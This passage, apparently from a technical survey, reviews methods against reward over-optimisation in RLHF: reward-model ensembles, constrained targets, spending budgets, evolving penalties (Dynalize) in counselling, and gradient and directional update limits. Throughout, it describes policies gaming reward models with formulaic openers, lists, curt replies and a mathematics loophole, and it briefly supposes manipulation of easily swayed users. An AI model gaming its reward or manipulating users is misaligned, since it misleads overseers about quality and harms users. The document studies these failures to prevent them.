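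$$R_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i R_i, \qquad R_{\text{worst}} = \min_i R_i, \qquad R_{\text{uncertain}} = R_{\text{mean}} - \lambda\, \mathrm{Var}(R_1, \dots, R_k).$$

Suppose five reward models each give an ordinary reply 3 points. Four of them give a strange reply 2 points, and the fifth gives it 9. Averaging doesn't remove the fifth model's error, because the strange reply still has the higher mean, 3.4 to 3. Taking the lowest score for each reply favors the ordinary one, 3 to 2. Subtracting $\lambda$ times the variance from the mean also favors the ordinary reply, whose reward stays at 3 because the models agree on it. The strange reply's scores have a variance of 7.84, so with $\lambda = 0.5$ its reward drops to −0.52.

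Coste and colleagues also used a large reward model in place of people, but they reversed a quarter of its choices to imitate disagreement among annotators. With best-of-$n$ sampling, averaging still led to over-optimisation on this noisy data, while the two more cautious rules prevented it. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules also needed a small KL penalty. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large to avoid over-optimisation, and the policy improved much less as a result. These experiments used single instructions, not conversations.

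In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) got less encouraging results with real human preferences, including choices between an assistant's replies in dialogues. They trained five language models from scratch, varying only the random seed, then turned each into five reward models. All 25 reward models had similar accuracy on ordinary dialogue data, but they disagreed about the replies that optimisation produced. Ensembles worked better when their members came from different language models, because members built on the same one shared more errors.

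The team also had to make scores comparable across models. A preference model's scores have no fixed zero, so one model might add 10 points to every reply to a certain prompt. Taking the lowest score would then just pick the model with the lowest starting point. To prevent this, the team added a training term that kept the scores for each pair close to zero.

Even the more varied ensembles didn't stop all the exploits. In the dialogue data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected replies were lists, so people had shown no clear preference for them. After reinforcement learning with an ensemble of five reward models, about half the policy's replies were lists. The reward models had apparently all learned to overrate them.

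*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that a larger ensemble of reward models brings the policy closer to the one their average reward favours. If each model's score is $r_i = r^* + b + \varepsilon_i$, where $r^*$ is true quality, the independent errors $\varepsilon_i$ average out but the shared error $b$ remains. Taking the lowest score instead of the average doesn't remove a shared error either, such as every model overrating lists.

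Ensembles also need more memory and computation, so *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) proposes estimating the uncertainty of a single reward model instead.

### Targets instead of weighted sums

Designers who want a policy to have several qualities usually reward each one and add the rewards with fixed weights. An extra point of warmth then adds the same amount to the total whether the policy is cold or already effusive. The yes-or-no reward in Echo-N1 limited this problem by giving no extra reward for extreme scores. Constraints limit it more flexibly by changing the weights during training.

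Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, set a target $\theta_i$ for each reward at the point where more of it stops improving quality. In their best version, the policy stays as close as possible to the original model while hitting every target:

$$\min_\pi \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) \quad \text{subject to} \quad v_i(\pi) = \theta_i \ \text{ for each reward } i,$$

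where $v_i$ is the expected total of reward $i$. The training program gives each reward a weight and keeps adjusting it. If the policy's score is below the target, the weight rises. If the score is above the target, the weight falls and can become negative, so that further gains on that reward cost the policy something.

In one study, researchers trained GPT-2, a small language model, to write the next turn in DailyDialog conversations. One reward measured how closely the wording matched the real reply, and the other measured whether the reply had the same intent, such as asking a question. Training on either reward alone made quality rise and then fall. Because the rewards were correlated, the best targets for the two together differed from those for each alone.

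The constrained policy had better final quality than one trained on a weighted sum, and it was more stable when training ran three times as long as planned. Targets 10% too high or too low gave worse results, so Moskovitz and colleagues still needed a measure of true quality to find the right ones. At first, this took ten training runs. Their measure averaged other automatic scores for wording and variety, so the study doesn't show that people would have preferred the constrained policy's replies.

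A constraint can also protect one quality while training improves another. Han and colleagues suggest this for Meta's Love reactions, because helpfulness fell as Love reactions increased when the reward was a weighted sum. Requiring a helpfulness score of at least 1.5 would have ruled out both of their Love-trained versions. They left the idea for future work, and it would depend on a helpfulness model that a policy could also learn to exploit.

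Constraints are more dependable when they limit something a program can count. In *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) at Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, trained customer service agents with simulated users whose satisfaction supplied the main reward. An agent could please these users by handing out compensation, so the researchers set a budget for it. The training program raises the penalty for each costly decision when average spending exceeds the budget and lowers it when spending falls below.

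The trained agents resolved more problems at lower cost than those trained by other methods. The budget addresses one obvious exploit of a satisfaction reward, but it doesn't prevent an agent from learning phrases that please the simulated user, since these don't count towards it.

### Penalties that change during training

Designers can limit compensation in advance because they know it is a risk, but they notice many other exploits only after a policy has found them. Gandhi and colleagues, for instance, blocked several tricks and then saw new ones appear.

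*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) presents Dynalize, a method that automates this search. Four of the five authors work at Sword Health, which sells digital health care and has a commercial interest in training a good counselling model. The researchers trained a 35-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 to write a counsellor's next reply, using 10,000 samples from real, anonymised conversations. The reward came from a preference model built on clinical psychologists' judgements.

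The method adds a list of penalties to that reward. At any point in training, a reply earns

$$R = s - \lambda\,(h_1 + h_2 + \dots + h_n).$$

Here $s$ is the preference model's score, and $n$ is the number of penalties currently on the list. The value $h_j$ is 1 if the reply shows the behaviour that penalty $j$ describes and 0 otherwise. Each penalty that applies lowers the reward by $\lambda = 0.5$.

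The list starts empty and changes as follows:

1. Every five steps, a large language model, GLM 5.2, reads 32 recent replies, two from each of 16 groups. It sees their scores and which ones training is about to reinforce.
2. It looks for a flaw that the preference model seems to reward and describes it in a sentence or two. The flaw must appear in at least two groups.
3. Another check discards the proposal if an existing penalty already covers it. At most one new penalty joins the list each time.
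4. A smaller language model, acting as the judge, checks every reply in training against the whole list.
5. A penalty leaves the list when none of the replies checked in a step triggers it.

Suppose a reply that opens with "Okay" and asks three questions at once scores 1.4, and a plainer reply scores 0.9. A penalty of 0.5 for each habit lowers the first reply to 0.4, below the plainer one. Penalizing only one habit would have left them tied. A high enough score from the preference model can still outweigh a penalty, which may be why the most common habits became rarer but never disappeared.

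### Results in counselling

The researchers trained one policy on the preference model alone and another with the penalties added, for 200 steps each. They tested both on MindEval, a benchmark in which a language model plays a patient for ten turns and another rates the conversation from 1 to 6 on five criteria.

| Policy | Best MindEval score | Average, steps 150–200 | Final score | Preference model's score, steps 150–200 |
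|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference model alone | 3.69 | 3.39 | 3.37 | 1.00 |
| With penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 | 3.80 | 0.92 |

Without penalties, the preference model's score kept rising while the MindEval score fell, which is the usual sign of over-optimisation. The penalties prevented most of that fall and lowered the preference model's score by only 0.08. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that difference corresponds to a predicted probability of only about 52% that psychologists would choose the unpenalised reply.

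Stopping the unpenalised run early, at its best point, would have given a score of 3.69, only 0.11 below the penalised policy's final score and 0.23 below its best. The benchmark has only 50 patient profiles, and the researchers report one run of each kind without margins of error, so the penalty's advantage over early stopping is much less certain than the 0.43-point difference at the end of the runs.

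Training on the preference model alone, without a penalty, made the counsellor formulaic. The share of replies beginning with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. In one conversation, a client said that irritation had "kinda" taken over. The unpenalised policy answered with a long summary of the client's week and three techniques to try at a family brunch. The penalised policy asked what it had looked like when the irritation took over, but then asked nearly the same question again.

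About half of the penalised policy's advantage late in training came from one MindEval criterion, which rates whether replies sound natural and avoid repeated phrases and templates. The penalised policy scored 3.66 on this criterion, against 2.52 for the unpenalised policy. Many of the penalties target something close to what the criterion rates, so some improvement was to be expected. The penalised policy also scored 0.19 to 0.35 points higher on each of the other four criteria, which include clinical accuracy and the relationship with the patient.

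The same method helped with short stories, where the reward came from a model of readers' preferences. With that reward alone, almost every story eventually contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The final score on a creative writing benchmark was 54.8 without penalties and 60.5 with them.

### Longer conversations and a retrained reward model

The main experiment used single-turn training, so the preference model could not detect habits that the policy repeated over a conversation. It might give a lower score to a reply beginning with "Okay" if the previous three replies had also begun that way. To test this, the researchers let the policy write up to four replies to a simulated patient and used the replies' average score as the reward.

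Without penalties, the MindEval score still rose and then fell while the reward kept rising. The policy returned to some of the same habits, such as asking several questions at once. With penalties, the score stayed high. This is good evidence that training over several turns doesn't fix a faulty judge of replies. It is weaker evidence about rewards based on how a conversation turns out, because the reward here was still an average of scores for individual replies.

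Another remedy is to train the preference model not to reward the exploits. The researchers took high-scoring replies that triggered no penalties and paired each with a reply to the same prompt that triggered at least one. They added about 15,000 of these pairs to the roughly 30,000 original training examples and trained a new preference model.

With the new pairs, the preference model's accuracy on the test set barely changed, from 78.48% to 78.61%, and a policy trained on that model alone again exploited it. Baldo and colleagues report that the new exploits were mostly different. One was to give very short replies, such as "Night." or "Talk soon.", that ended a conversation without any warmth. Training on the new pairs may have made the preference model penalize long, elaborate replies so heavily that it overrated very short ones.

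Some of the faults that retraining targeted also returned, including asking several questions at once and repeating the client's words before asking something. But the researchers tried only one round of retraining, and the judge rather than psychologists decided which replies in the new pairs had a fault. Several rounds with new human judgements might work better, but would cost more.

### What the penalties can miss

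Language models did nearly all the checking. GLM 5.2 proposed the penalties, played the patients in MindEval and rated the conversations, so its ratings could have favoured a policy trained to suit its own preferences. Two other language models rated the same conversations and also scored the penalised policy higher late in training, by 0.46 and 0.64 points, against 0.45 for GLM 5.2. The difference is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of one judge. However, no psychologists or patients compared the two policies, and three of the paper's authors also helped create MindEval.

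Some penalties are debatable as counselling advice. They discourage explaining why a technique works, offering a choice of topics and presenting an observation tentatively, though a counsellor might have good reason to do any of these. The preference model may have rewarded some of these habits because psychologists liked them in moderation. Five of the 20 penalties concern overlong explanations, despite the check for duplicates, so a reply could be penalised more than once for the same passage.

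The method also can't act until an exploit has appeared. Replies starting with "Okay" spread just as quickly in the penalised run until a penalty covered them. Baldo and colleagues acknowledge this limit and the extra computation needed to judge every reply.

Rare exploits would be harder to catch. If a policy learned to manipulate only the 2% of users who are easily swayed, as in the simulations by Williams and colleagues, such users would appear in two or more of the 16 groups in only about 4% of checks. Even then, the language model would have to detect what those few replies had in common, though each might look supportive on its own.

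### Other methods from 2026

Some methods restrict how training changes the model instead of changing the reward. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) penalises large gradients, which steers training away from solutions where small parameter changes have a large effect on the reward. The paper tests this as a replacement for the KL penalty in preference training with small Qwen models. The gradient penalty worked well even with less accurate reward models, though periodically resetting the reference model worked slightly better with the most accurate one.

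*Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) restricts the directions in which reinforcement learning can change a model's parameters. The method first trains the model briefly on clean examples and records the main directions in which they move. During reinforcement learning, it keeps only the part of each update that lies along those directions.

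One experiment trained a model on mathematics problems with a loophole that let it earn the reward without solving them. With ordinary training, the true score peaked at 0.505 and fell to zero by the end of the second pass through the data. Gradient regularisation delayed the collapse, but the score still fell to zero. Restricting updates to five directions kept the score at 0.529.

The table compares these methods with the year's other proposals.

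| Method | What it changes | Where the researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Evolving penalties (Baldo and colleagues) | The reward, as exploits appear | Counselling conversations and short stories |
| Cost budget (Gao, Zhang and colleagues) | The charge for costly decisions | Simulated customer service conversations |
| Rubric dropout (Yang and colleagues) | Which criteria count at each step | Single answers to medical and scientific questions |
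| Gradient regularisation | The size of the gradients | Preference training and school mathematics |
| Trusted directions (Deng and colleagues) | The direction of updates | Mathematics only |

Deng and colleagues name multi-turn training as a next step. Applying their method to conversation would require clean examples to identify which directions are reliable. Correct solutions can serve as those examples in mathematics, but for counselling, developers would need good replies that the preference model scores incorrectly. Finding such replies is the same problem that made the reward unreliable.
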